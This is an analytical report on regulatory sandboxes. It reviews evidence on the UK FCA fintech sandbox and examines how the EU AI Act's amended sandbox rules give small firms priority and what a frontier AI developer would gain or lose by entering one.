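The FCA also decided licence applications from companies it had supported about 40% faster than usual, according to its report *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). Suppose a startup spends £50,000 a month on salaries and rent while it waits. If it gets its licence in six months instead of ten, it saves £200,000. But the 40% covers all the FCA's innovation services, not just the sandbox, and measures only how long the FCA took to decide an application. A startup that spent three months getting into the sandbox would have to subtract that time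 from the gain.

Some businesses are hard to test on a small scale. Startups that wanted to run a trading venue, where investors buy and sell financial instruments, needed substantial capital and stress-tested systems even for a small trial. Like would-be insurers, they struggled to get a licence within the sandbox.

A startup also learns from a live test whether anyone wants its product. About a third of the companies that tested in the first cohort, or roughly six, made major changes to their business model before launching. The property company that guaranteed a sale within 90 days found more demand than it expected and used customers' reactions to choose between prices.

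Small companies had more trouble finding customers for their tests, because few started with any. Many solved this by working with a larger company. By 2019, about half of all sandbox tests involved a partnership between a startup and an established firm. In one test, customers let a large firm share their current-account data with a small technology company, which worked out when each customer could afford to move money into savings. These customers saved at a significantly higher rate than a comparable group. The technology company gained access to customers and data it would have struggled to get alone.

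### Advice that a startup could not easily buy

A bank can spread its legal costs over millions of customers, while a startup may have to pay for legal research before it has any. Fintech startups told the US Government Accountability Office that uncertainty about the rules had led some companies to delay products or keep them out of the United States, according to UNSGSA and CCAF's *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report by a United Nations working group and a Cambridge research centre.

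A participant in the FCA's sandbox can ask its case officer questions, and the case officer brings in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA. Participants told the FCA that this helped them understand the rules, launch sooner and spend less on outside consultants. The FCA did not say how much time or money they saved. The saving can only be partial, because the company still has to work out how to comply.

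According to AFI's *Innovative Regulatory Approaches* (2024), a guide from a network of financial regulators, guidance fills gaps in knowledge and saves resources, which matters most to early-stage companies. Established companies may instead use the same conversations to learn where policy is heading, which helps them decide on larger investments.

### Easier access to investors

A potential investor in a financial startup has to judge the founders, the product, and whether the regulator will allow the business to operate. The founders usually know much more about all three. A sandbox place can narrow that gap, since the FCA has examined the plan and will supervise the test. A licence helps too. Participants told the FCA that investors could be reluctant to work with fintech companies without one.

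At least 40% of the companies that completed a test in the first cohort received investment during or after the test. By 2019, startups from that cohort had raised £135 million in equity, though one or two very large deals could account for most of that total. More recently, Amplifi, the startup that makes financial documents clearer, raised about £2.7 million after working with the FCA. Some of these companies would have found investors anyway.

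The economists Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche tried to estimate how much the sandbox helped companies raise money, and summarised their study in VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*. Using data on money raised by British fintech companies from early 2014 to mid-2019, they compared companies that had entered the sandbox with others that would enter later. Companies raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000 on average, in the two years after entry.

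Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%. If quarters were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years would rise from about 40% to 54%.

The gains were larger for smaller and younger companies, which investors usually know least about. Companies in the sandbox also attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from outside the UK, who would find it harder to check a British startup. Companies gained less if their chief executive had a background in law. These results fit the idea that the sandbox makes up for investors' lack of information and companies' lack of legal expertise.

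Allen notes that the version of the study published in the *Review of Finance* also covers survival and patents. The study concludes that sandboxes help young fintech companies raise capital and "spur innovative activity". It doesn't claim that sandboxes benefit society overall, because public money often pays for them and consumers' interests matter too.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had introduced sandboxes, including the UK and Singapore, with nine that had not, including the United States and Germany. After the sandbox countries introduced them, their total venture investment in fintech rose by an average of 37.7%, and the average size of an investment rose by 86.4%. Both increases were larger than in the other countries. The number of investments did not change significantly, so there is little sign that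 more startups found backers.

A comparison of countries is also weak evidence about the firms that enter sandboxes. Most fintech companies never enter one, and a government that opens a sandbox may be trying to attract investors in other ways too. Goo and Heo adjusted for differences in financial markets and capacity for innovation, but eighteen countries are too few to rule out many other explanations.

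### Does the sandbox improve companies or pick good ones?

Participants could do better than other startups for three reasons. The FCA might choose companies that would have succeeded anyway. Investors might fund a company because they see its admission as a sign of quality. Or the advice and testing might improve the company itself.

If two equally good startups apply and the FCA has room for only one, the one it admits may raise more money because of the FCA's name. That is a real gain, even if the startup learns nothing from the test. The other may then find it harder to raise money, which is part of what worries Allen about regulators "picking winners".

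Cornelli and colleagues removed much of the selection bias by comparing early entrants with later ones, since the FCA eventually chose all of them. The timing of applications could still bias the comparison, because a startup may apply just when it is ready to grow and would have looked for investors then even without a sandbox.

Their method cannot separate the stamp of approval from the benefit of advice, because a company gets both when it enters. In a passage that Allen quotes, they accept that selection "could serve as a stamp of approval". The smaller gain for companies whose chief executives have a legal background suggests that the benefit comes from advice, because those companies need less of it. But investors may also trust a lawyer to handle the regulator, which would make the stamp worth less to those companies too.

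*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports a less favourable result. It pairs each sandbox startup with a fast-growing company founded in the same industry and year that had not taken part. The sandbox companies were larger, with an average of 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17% of quarters against 13%. But this lead neither appeared nor widened after they entered, which suggests that the sandbox did not cause it. They had raised money in about 20% of quarters before entry and 16% afterwards, although the fall was not statistically significant.

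Hellmann and colleagues concluded that choosing good companies mattered more than improving them. They got a similar result when they limited the comparison to companies that had entered and those that had not yet entered, much as Cornelli and colleagues had. They think the studies may disagree partly because Cornelli and colleagues' statistical model let the effect of entry vary with a company's characteristics, while their own estimated a single effect for all companies.

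The fundraising comparison also had a small sample, with only 38 sandbox companies. A rough calculation from the published estimates gives a plausible range for the effect of entry, from a fall of eight percentage points to a rise of six in the chance of raising money in a given quarter. The three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range. In relative terms, however, their effect was a rise of a half. For the companies in this comparison, which were already raising money in 20% of quarters, that would mean almost ten extra points, which is outside the range. The two studies are therefore compatible if the sandbox adds a few percentage points to a startup's chances, but not if it raises them by half.

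Survival figures have the same selection problem. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*, around 80% of successful applicants were still operating, compared with 57% of those the FCA had turned down. But companies that meet the FCA's readiness condition should last longer than those that don't, even if the sandbox has no effect.

Some of the benefit may go to companies that never apply. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a startup entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of its competitors raised money after a year. This may be because competitors can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. The first regulated crowdfunding platform for buying shares in startups agreed with the FCA that investors could use short online tutorials and quizzes to certify themselves as suitable. Later platforms could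 expect the FCA to accept the same approach. A startup may therefore benefit from letting a competitor go first, unless it needs the licence or publicity itself.

### Why companies applied and what it cost them

Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) lists contact with the regulator, the chance to test on real customers and greater credibility in the market among participants' main reasons for applying. Participants also valued the publicity, and some described acceptance as a "badge of honour" that impressed customers and investors.

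Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance interviewed "several firms" from the first four cohorts, most of them startups, according to the APPG on FinTech (2018), a parliamentary group. Deloitte called this research a survey, but the interviews cannot show how common each view was. They are useful for understanding what participants cared about, though they did not cover companies that had considered the sandbox and decided against it.

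The main burden on participants was time and effort. Most found the authorisation process daunting, including interpreting the FCA's rulebook, and founders with no background in financial services struggled most. Opening a business bank account took a long time and delayed some tests. Companies also had to find willing customers and run the trial alongside their normal work. At the end, some were unsure whether they had formally left the sandbox or whom to contact next.

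The burdens of a sandbox fall hardest on the companies with the most to gain from it. A founder who has never dealt with a financial regulator needs the case officer's help more than a former banker does, but also has to spend more time on the paperwork. Deloitte suggested that startups invest in their own legal and compliance staff, but this spending offsets part of what they save on outside advice.

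### Could advice alone do the job?

A startup that mainly needs someone to explain the rules may not need a live test. UNSGSA and CCAF concluded from interviews with regulators that most of the regulatory questions behind sandbox tests could be resolved without live testing. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox. Only 40 of them applied, and about 30 of those later withdrew or went ahead without a sandbox, which left around ten, or 7% of the 140.

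By the same report's estimate, sandboxes around the world had supported about 100 companies by 2019, while the Dutch innovation hub alone had answered questions from around 600. Allen argues that guidance is worth far more to participants than relief from the rules.

The experience of moneyGPS, the Australian company with a financial guidance product, supports this view. An informal steer from Innovation Pathways was enough for the company to refine the product, decide what to offer in the UK and choose to enter the market through a partner.

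The Singapore figures are less decisive than they look. Some of the 30 companies may have withdrawn because they had lost interest or run out of money, not because the regulator had answered their question. Singapore also treats its sandbox as a last step, for cases in which guidance has failed and a rule may need to change, so few companies are likely to get that far. The British scheme mostly serves startups that can't trade without a licence, and they still need one after the regulator has answered their questions. Laka, the bicycle insurance startup, needed both a licence and an answer.

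Advice also doesn't help a firm when a rule plainly forbids its product. Malaysian law once required companies to check new customers' identities in person, which made it hard to open accounts online, especially for people in rural areas. WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, used the central bank's sandbox to test remote checks on real customers. The test satisfied the central bank, which then allowed money-transfer companies to verify customers with selfies and other remote methods, according to UNSGSA and CCAF.

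Companies probably learn about the rules mostly from advice, while the trial matters when a company needs a licence, a change in the rules or evidence that its product works. Neither of the British fundraising studies can measure the value of each separately, because sandbox participants get both. A better test would compare sandbox participants with similar startups that received only advice from the FCA.

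### Which gains depend on being small, unlicensed or unknown

Restricted authorisation helps only a company that lacks the licence it needs, which has little to do with the company's size. A supermarket chain that wanted to start lending could be in the same position as a startup, while a two-person advisory firm that already holds the right licence would gain nothing from a restricted one.

Free guidance is most useful to a company that is both small and inexperienced. An eight-person startup whose founder used to work for a regulator may need little of it. Help finding customers also matters less to a company that already has plenty.

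The effect on investors depends on how much they already know about a company. It should be strongest for a young startup looking for its first backers, especially abroad, and weak for a company with a long public record, which investors can judge without the FCA's help.

Relief from a rule is different, because a rule can block companies of any size. Malaysia's ban on remote identity checks would have stopped a large money-transfer company as well as a new one, and network separation kept Korea's biggest banks from using generative AI.

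## How the EU AI Act gives small firms priority

The FCA favours small companies through its own admission criteria, whereas the EU's AI Act requires national authorities to give eligible small firms priority access to AI sandboxes, normally free of charge. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union revised the sandbox rules in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. The regulation gave somewhat larger companies a few of the same advantages but left the main ones to the smallest firms.

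### What every country must offer

Under Article 57 of the Act, every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. Member states can run one jointly or join an existing sandbox that gives their companies equivalent coverage.

Article 58 lets any provider of an AI system apply, whatever its size, and requires the authority to announce its decision within three months. The FCA's two-stage review takes about as long. SMEs enter free, although an authority may fairly and proportionately recover exceptional costs from them.

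These rules depend on a separate implementing regulation, because Article 58 only lists what the Commission must include in it. The Commission adopted that regulation on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. National authorities therefore have less than nine months between the final rules and the deadline. Marcelin warned in April that countries were having to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without this guidance.

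The deadline is also tight for companies. The requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a startup that applies at once may not hear back until 2 November, a month before the requirements take effect. A six-month test would run until the following May. The startup could use that time to prepare for a later launch, but it could not start selling its product in the meantime unless the product already complied. Countries can avoid this problem by opening early, as Spain did with its pilot.

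### Who counts as small

The Act takes its definition of an SME from a 2003 Commission recommendation, which sets limits of 250 staff and either €50 million in turnover or a €43 million balance sheet. The 2026 amendments added a second category, the small mid-cap, for companies that have outgrown those limits. Under a 2025 recommendation, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

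The priority rule covers "SMEs, including start-ups", so a two-year-old company with 300 employees would normally miss out. A small laboratory with no sales could benefit however much money it has raised, even if it had, for example, 90 staff in Paris and €1.5 billion in the bank. A very large training run would not affect its status, because spending on rented computing power counts towards neither staff nor turnover.

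Ownership is more likely to cost the laboratory its SME status. If another company holds between 25% and 50% of the laboratory, the laboratory must add a matching share of that company's staff and finances to its own. For example, if a chipmaker with 30,000 employees held a 30% stake, the laboratory would have to add 9,000 people to its headcount and would lose its SME status. If the stake were 24%, it would not have to add any. Venture capital funds can usually hold up to half of a company without affecting its status, as long as they don't control it.

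Such a company is plausible. Mistral, a French developer, released its first language model in September 2023, five months after its founding, when it had at most a few dozen employees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now far exceed both sets of limits.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This measure of a model's power does not affect sandbox priority, so the Paris laboratory could be a small firm under the sandbox rules while also providing a model that the EU treats as a systemic risk.

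The laboratory would still need an AI system, such as a chatbot, to enter the sandbox, since a model alone would not qualify. Once it began selling that chatbot, its turnover could soon pass €50 million, but it would keep its SME status until it had exceeded the limits for two financial years in a row. After that it might count as a small mid-cap, which has fewer advantages.

### What small mid-caps get

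The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by a law firm, makes it possible to check each sandbox provision for the two categories:

| Provision | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in national sandboxes (Article 62) | Yes, with a registered office or branch in the EU | No |
| Free entry (Article 58) | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | No |
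| Priority in a Union-level sandbox (Article 57) | Yes | Yes |
| Mention in the aim of faster market access (Article 57) | Yes | Yes |

Only the first three provisions affect admission or fees. Small mid-caps benefit from just one of them, which applies to a sandbox that does not exist yet. In national sandboxes, small mid-caps compete on the same terms as the largest companies, and an authority may charge them its actual costs. The implementing regulation gives public bodies the same free entry as SMEs.

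This fits poorly with the reasons the European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave for creating the category. They argued that small mid-caps grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but struggle with similar paperwork, and they wanted to ease the transition for companies that outgrow the SME limits. But they did not amend Article 62 or the rule on free entry, so a company that grows from 240 to 260 employees and stays there will lose both its priority and its free place in national sandboxes.

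### What priority does when places are short

Priority does not stop other firms from applying, and it matters only when there are more suitable applicants than places. An SME without an office in the EU can also enter a national sandbox, but it does not get priority.

A hypothetical sandbox has 20 places and 60 eligible applicants, of which 45 are SMEs with EU offices and 15 are larger companies. A lottery would give each applicant a 33% chance and admit, on average, 15 SMEs and five larger companies. If the authority admitted SMEs first, they would take all 20 places. Each SME's chance would rise to 44%, and no larger company would get in.

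The effect of priority depends on who applies and how many places there are. If only 12 of the 60 applicants were SMEs, all 12 would get in and the other 48 companies would compete for the remaining eight places. With 60 places, the authority could admit every applicant, so priority would have no effect.

An authority could also give SMEs weaker priority by ranking all applications on merit and using SME status only to break ties. Suppose 13 SMEs and five larger companies submitted the best 18 applications, and several applicants tied for the last two places. SMEs would take both places, and the sandbox would admit 15 SMEs and five larger companies, the same as the average result of the lottery.

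Article 62 gives SMEs priority access to sandboxes "to the extent that they fulfil the eligibility conditions and selection criteria", but it does not specify how authorities should apply this priority. The wording is easy to apply to a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the product is an AI system, but harder to apply to a criterion such as innovation, which a project can meet to a greater or lesser degree. If an authority sets a low pass mark and then takes SMEs first, larger companies may rarely get in. If the pass mark is high, few SMEs may qualify and priority will matter less.

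Article 58 suggests that small firms' priority may matter less, because it requires sandboxes to allow "broad and equal access" and keep up with demand. If authorities did keep up with demand, they would never have to choose between a startup and a bank. But the implementing regulation also lets them consider their resources when deciding how many applicants to accept. Marcelin expects those resources to vary between countries, so priority could determine whether a company gets in to one country's sandbox but make no difference in another's.

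Spain's pilot chose its 12 participants under a royal decree of November 2023, which predates the AI Act. Under the decree, assessors consider an applicant's size alongside factors such as innovation and the maturity of the system, and being a startup or an SME counts in the applicant's favour. A larger company could still win a place with a stronger project, and Airbus and Adevinta were both selected. Under a strict SMEs-first rule, they would have got in only if fewer than 12 suitable SMEs had applied.

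### What authorities look for

The implementing regulation sets common selection criteria for the whole EU. Authorities consider:

- the legal or practical difficulties that the project faces, such as an unclear requirement or the lack of a place to test
- how much the authority and the wider sector could learn from it
- its benefit to the public and to EU policy
- how innovative the AI system is
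- how mature the proposal is, given the authority's capacity.

They can add other criteria if these are reasonable and proportionate, and can focus on particular sectors for a time.

None of these criteria favours small firms outright. The first concerns difficulties in the project, whereas the FCA's need-for-support test concerns the company's resources, so a multinational with an unclear legal question could meet it as easily as a startup. In the EU system, small firms get their advantage from the separate priority rule.

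The definition of innovation probably suits small firms that build on other companies' models. A system can qualify through new technology, a new use of existing technology, or a new way of complying with the law. For example, a startup that adapts a licensed language model to check building plans would not need to have invented any part of the model.

An earlier version was less favourable to young companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a December draft, included "the maturity and economic viability of the proposal" among its criteria. A startup with no revenue could find it hard to prove viability, much as Korean startups struggled with their regulator's test of financial soundness.

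The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, criticized the viability criterion in its *EDPS Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026). It pointed out that the AI Act contains no such criterion and thought that authorities might find viability impossible to assess. It asked for objective measures if the Commission kept the criterion. The adopted regulation's explanation of its selection criteria still refers to a proposal's maturity but no longer mentions economic viability.

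Applicants to an EU sandbox can challenge a rejection, unlike companies that fail the FCA's first check. The authority must give its reasons, show the applicant its file and hear the applicant's side. An appeal could reveal that the authority ignored the priority rule, but a company with little money may prefer to improve its application and reapply.

### A Union-level sandbox for companies with their own models

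The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, to set up its own sandbox. It would cover the AI systems that Article 75(1) places under the AI Office's exclusive supervision.

The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same group. One example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. The office also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

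A national authority supervises recruitment software that a startup builds on a licensed model, but the AI Office supervises the same software if the model's developer builds it. Airbus's assistant in the Spanish pilot runs on Google's Gemini, so its use of a frontier model would not move supervision from a national authority to the AI Office.

Some systems based on a company's own model are exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for those related to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and those used in critical infrastructure or the courts, as well as some systems provided by financial institutions, police forces and border authorities.

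The Union-level sandbox would fit frontier developers best of all the sandboxes under the Act, but Article 57 gives SMEs and small mid-caps priority in it. The European Parliament and Council justified this as a way to foster innovation and encourage the uptake of AI. Unlike the priority that Article 62 gives in national sandboxes, this priority is not limited to companies with an EU office.

Few small firms may qualify for the AI Office's sandbox. The Paris laboratory could enter with its chatbot. A small supplier might also qualify if a very large platform had built the supplier's AI into its service, because Article 75(1) is not limited to systems the platform itself developed. But most small AI companies build on other developers' models and sell to customers much smaller than the largest platforms. If the sandbox had ten places and four suitable small firms applied, six places would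 remain for frontier developers and other large companies. Small firms' priority would be a serious obstacle to these larger companies only if the AI Office offered very few places.

The sandbox does not exist yet. The law firm CMS, writing about the original proposal, expected the AI Office to operate it from 2028. Under the adopted article, the AI Office "may" establish the sandbox, but no date is set. The implementing regulation of November 2026 still describes it as a possibility.

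It is unclear whether a company could take a chatbot built on its own model to a national sandbox. The amendments preserve countries' power to run sandboxes for systems "under their supervision", which would exclude most such chatbots. They also aim to avoid overlap between national and Union-level sandboxes. But any provider covered by the AI Act should be able to apply to a sandbox if it meets the conditions, according to a passage of the implementing regulation reproduced by Europalov. A cautious national authority might reject the chatbot, leaving its developer with no AI Act sandbox to enter.

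### Why small firms go first, and whether they can use the advantage

The Commission's main reason for priority is that SMEs have few administrative staff to help them understand and follow the Act. Missing technical standards make the problem worse. If a company follows a harmonised standard, an officially recognised set of technical instructions, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, was out, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Until the others appear, companies have to work out for themselves what a requirement such as "accuracy" means for their product, and a sandbox gives a small firm someone to ask.

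Putting small firms first could keep out larger systems that would be more useful to test. A regulator might learn more from a recruitment tool that screens ten million applicants a year than from one that screens ten thousand, and mistakes in the larger system could harm more people. The selection criteria favour projects the regulator can learn from, but an authority that takes SMEs first once they pass a minimum standard could still choose the smaller tool. That choice is easier to justify when the larger company can get its answer without help than when the law is unclear to everyone.

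Priority also doesn't help a startup that never applies. Entry is free for startups, but applying and taking part use employees' time. After admission, a company has to agree a sandbox plan with the authority. In the Commission's draft, this plan covers the timetable and objectives, the legal requirements being examined, any use of personal data and, where necessary, safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the application, the plan and the test together occupied one employee for six months, an eight-person startup would give up an eighth of its workforce for that period, while a company with 800 employees would give up about 0.1%.

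The AI Act tries to reduce this burden. Procedures must be simple enough for SMEs with little legal and administrative capacity, and authorities across the EU should use common templates. Member states must offer training and answer small firms' questions about the Act, including how to take part in a sandbox. A startup can also apply together with a customer or another partner. A hospital that wants to use a startup's diagnostic software might supply the data protection expertise that the startup lacks.

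Differences between national sandboxes may work against small firms. Marcelin warns that companies could choose the less demanding ones. This choice is more attractive because participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU. A large company with offices and lawyers in several countries can compare sandboxes more easily than a startup that knows only its home regulator.

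In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets the proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. In December, member states agreed on common principles and called for low administrative burdens, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

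It may be hard to tell whether these measures bring in more small firms. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, starting a year after their sandbox opens. Article 57 requires the reports to cover results, incidents and lessons learned, but does not specifically require a breakdown of applicants and participants by firm size.

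## What a frontier developer would gain and lose by entering

Priority for small firms affects only large companies that want a sandbox place, and a frontier developer has few reasons to want one. A national AI sandbox has no authority over the rules for the developer's models, can waive very little and cannot certify the developer's products. The developer would also have to show a regulator an unfinished product, and entering the sandbox might delay the launch.

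### Which products a national sandbox could help with

Suppose a frontier developer with a turnover of €50 billion plans to launch four things in the EU: a new general-purpose model, an upgrade to its chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants and a research assistant for judges. The last three run on its own models.

The new model cannot enter a sandbox, because sandboxes are for AI systems rather than models. The AI Act still requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, give enough information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

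Under Article 88, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, only the European Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through the AI Office. The rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A national authority therefore could not settle whether the developer had tested its model thoroughly enough for, say, the ability to help hackers. It might offer an opinion, since Article 57 lets it give guidance on the Act's obligations and does not exclude those for models, but the opinion would not bind the Commission. At most, if the developer agreed, the Commission could read the sandbox report and take it into account.

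The chatbot upgrade is a poor fit too. Article 57 describes sandboxes as places to develop and test systems before they reach the market, but millions of people may already use the chatbot. The Commission's draft rules also limited entry to systems not yet on the market, as The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains. A major new version might count as a new system, but a routine upgrade probably would not.

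The recruitment tool is a high-risk system, so it raises the kind of questions that sandboxes are meant to answer. But it falls under the AI Office, so a national sandbox might not admit it. A startup with a similar tool built on a licensed model would not have that problem. The frontier developer already has information about how its own model behaves, whereas the startup would depend on the model developer's documentation and could ask the national authority whether it was good enough.

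Only the research assistant for judges clearly belongs in a national sandbox, because national authorities still supervise most high-risk systems for the courts. An authority could help the developer work out how to measure the assistant's accuracy and how to let judges check and override its suggestions. This help would be useful, but it would apply to only a small part of the developer's business.

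### There is little to waive

Laka, the bicycle insurer, could not sell policies without a licence, so a restricted one was valuable to it. A frontier developer can release a model in most countries without a licence. China is an exception because it requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and be registered with the government.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Neither step requires it to wait for approval. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model, even if the developer has joined a sandbox.

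Most testing before release needs no permission either. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore test a new model on its own computers, or pay outside specialists to attack it, without entering a sandbox.

High-risk systems need an assessment before launch, but, as Ahern points out, the Act does not generally require companies to apply to a public authority for approval. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment, the company carries out the assessment itself. The sandbox can help the company with the assessment but does not exempt it from doing one.

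An AI Act sandbox also does not relax the rules in general. Ahern finds the Act unclear here, because rules about putting a system on the market might seem not to cover one still in testing. She concludes that the relevant parts of the Act probably do apply, since Article 57(12) protects participants from fines but does not make a breach lawful. Data protection, consumer and competition law also continue to apply. Article 57(11) only requires authorities to use their existing discretion to support innovation.

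Article 59 makes one narrow exception for personal data. A participant may reuse data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain systems in the public interest, in areas such as disease detection, energy and public transport. A developer that wanted more conversations to train a general chatbot would not qualify. Participants must also show that anonymous or synthetic data would not work, keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. Ahern expects many companies to find these conditions too burdensome.

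Other sandboxes, including some in US states, can be more generous. The principles that EU countries agreed in December 2026 also allow for temporary exemptions within a sandbox, The Brussels Times reported. But the principles are not binding and cannot change the AI Act.

### No certificate at the end

A company that finishes an AI Act sandbox can ask for written proof of what it did there. It also gets an exit report on the activities, the results and what the company and the authority learned. The authorities that police the market and notified bodies (organisations that check certain high-risk products before sale) must take these documents "positively into account". This is meant to speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent".

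But the documents do not give a product the presumption of conformity that it would get from following a harmonised standard. Another authority could therefore read a good exit report and still decide the product breaks the law. A recruitment tool, which the company assesses itself, may have no outside assessment to speed up.

Ahern discusses a proposal to link exit reports to simpler and faster assessments, so that companies need not prove the same thing twice. This would make sandboxes more attractive to companies of every size. The objection is that customers might treat a short supervised test as proof that a product is safe, and companies might enter mainly for the label. Luxembourg plans something in between. Its sandbox will offer "an assurance of compliance" but will not certify products, and notified bodies will keep the final decision.

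Until there is a harmonised standard for their duties, model providers can rely on an EU code of practice to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine for breaking the rules on models. A sandbox offers nothing comparable for those rules, so a developer with limited time for EU compliance would do better to spend it on the code.

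Until the standards for high-risk systems are published, sandboxes are useful even to a company with excellent lawyers. After that, a large company will be able to follow the standards without help, while a startup may still struggle to afford the necessary testing and expertise.

### Other ways to test and get advice

Large companies may prefer to rely on their own lawyers rather than enter a sandbox. Ahern reports "some anecdotal evidence" from people who advise companies on the AI Act, who suggest that larger firms with good advice and strong testing may feel confident enough to go straight to the conformity assessment. A sandbox could lengthen the process and duplicate work.

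This fits the incentives, but it is weak evidence. It comes from advisers, not from companies that considered a sandbox and decided against it, and it is not specific to frontier developers. It also concerns what firms might do, because few sandboxes were open when Ahern wrote. A developer's own account of such a decision would be more informative, especially if it showed whether cost, secrecy or lack of interest mattered most.

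A company can also test a high-risk system on real users without entering a sandbox. Ahern calls this testing "unsupervised", but Article 60 sets quite strict conditions:

- The company submits a test plan to the authority and needs its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company can normally go ahead.
- It registers the test in an EU database and, if it is based elsewhere, appoints a legal representative in the EU.
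- Participants give informed consent, except in some police tests, and can withdraw at any time.
- People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of another six.

A company that runs its test outside the sandbox avoids the application process and close guidance, but the authority can still inspect the test without warning and stop it after a serious incident.

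The main advantage of Article 60 is speed. An authority has 30 days to decide on a test plan, but up to three months to decide on a sandbox application, and a sandbox participant then has to agree a plan as well. A sandbox can be more flexible once the test starts, because the authority may relax the time limit and one of the conditions on vulnerable participants. This might matter for a medical system that needs two years of results, but less for a tool that ranks job applicants.

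Real-world testing is also the closest thing the Act has to a waiver. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot, 2024) explains that such a test does not count as putting a system on the market, so most of the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Since companies can get this benefit outside a sandbox, it gives them little reason to enter one.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, so it would not help with the general chatbot. The developer could test the chatbot on its own staff or release it to a small group of customers first. But a limited release would not exempt the chatbot from the Act, because even a free service can be on the market if the company supplies it as part of its business.

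Frontier developers also deal with governments directly. In 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary arrangements. The tests covered dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but not legal compliance. In the EU, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a model provider before demanding information or access. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers a more serious kind of contact, in which a developer would have to deal with the Commission whether or not it had entered a sandbox.

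Other services are less relevant to a company of this size. Private firms sell sandbox-like testing that does not expose the customer to a regulator. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk answers questions about the law, mainly for startups and SMEs. Ahern expects these services to both compete with and complement sandboxes.

### What entering could cost

#### Disclosure

A company may have to show a sandbox authority its algorithms, data and commercial plans, and the same officials may be working with its competitors. Ahern thinks this could put companies off even though officials have a duty of confidentiality. Under Article 78, authorities may ask only for data they strictly need. They must protect that data against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. The exit report stays private unless both the company and the authority agree to publish it. Spain went further in its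 pilot and promised permanent confidentiality.

A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are its training methods and its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A leak could cost the developer far more than a single product is worth. But the authority would not normally need the weights to test a research assistant for judges. It could learn most of what it needed by using the assistant and studying the results.

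Staying out of a sandbox would not guarantee secrecy. Once a high-risk system is on the market, authorities can demand its documentation and the data used to develop it, and can see the source code if other checks prove insufficient. The Commission has similar powers over models. Entering a sandbox adds the disadvantage of disclosing information earlier, while the product still has faults, and without being ordered to.

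Ahern describes the related fear that regulators will not like what they find "under the hood". If a participant discovers a serious problem in the sandbox, the authority will know about it too. This risk should discourage badly prepared companies more than well-prepared ones, whatever their size.

#### Suspension

Under Article 57(11), participants must deal with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that testing reveals. If they cannot, the authority may suspend the test or their participation, temporarily or permanently, and must tell the AI Office if it does.

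A suspension could put a startup with one product out of business, because customers and investors may leave before the startup fixes the problem. A frontier developer could survive the loss of its assistant for judges. But the AI Office also supervises the developer's models, so if the assistant invented court decisions, for example, the office might ask whether other products built on the same model had the same weakness.

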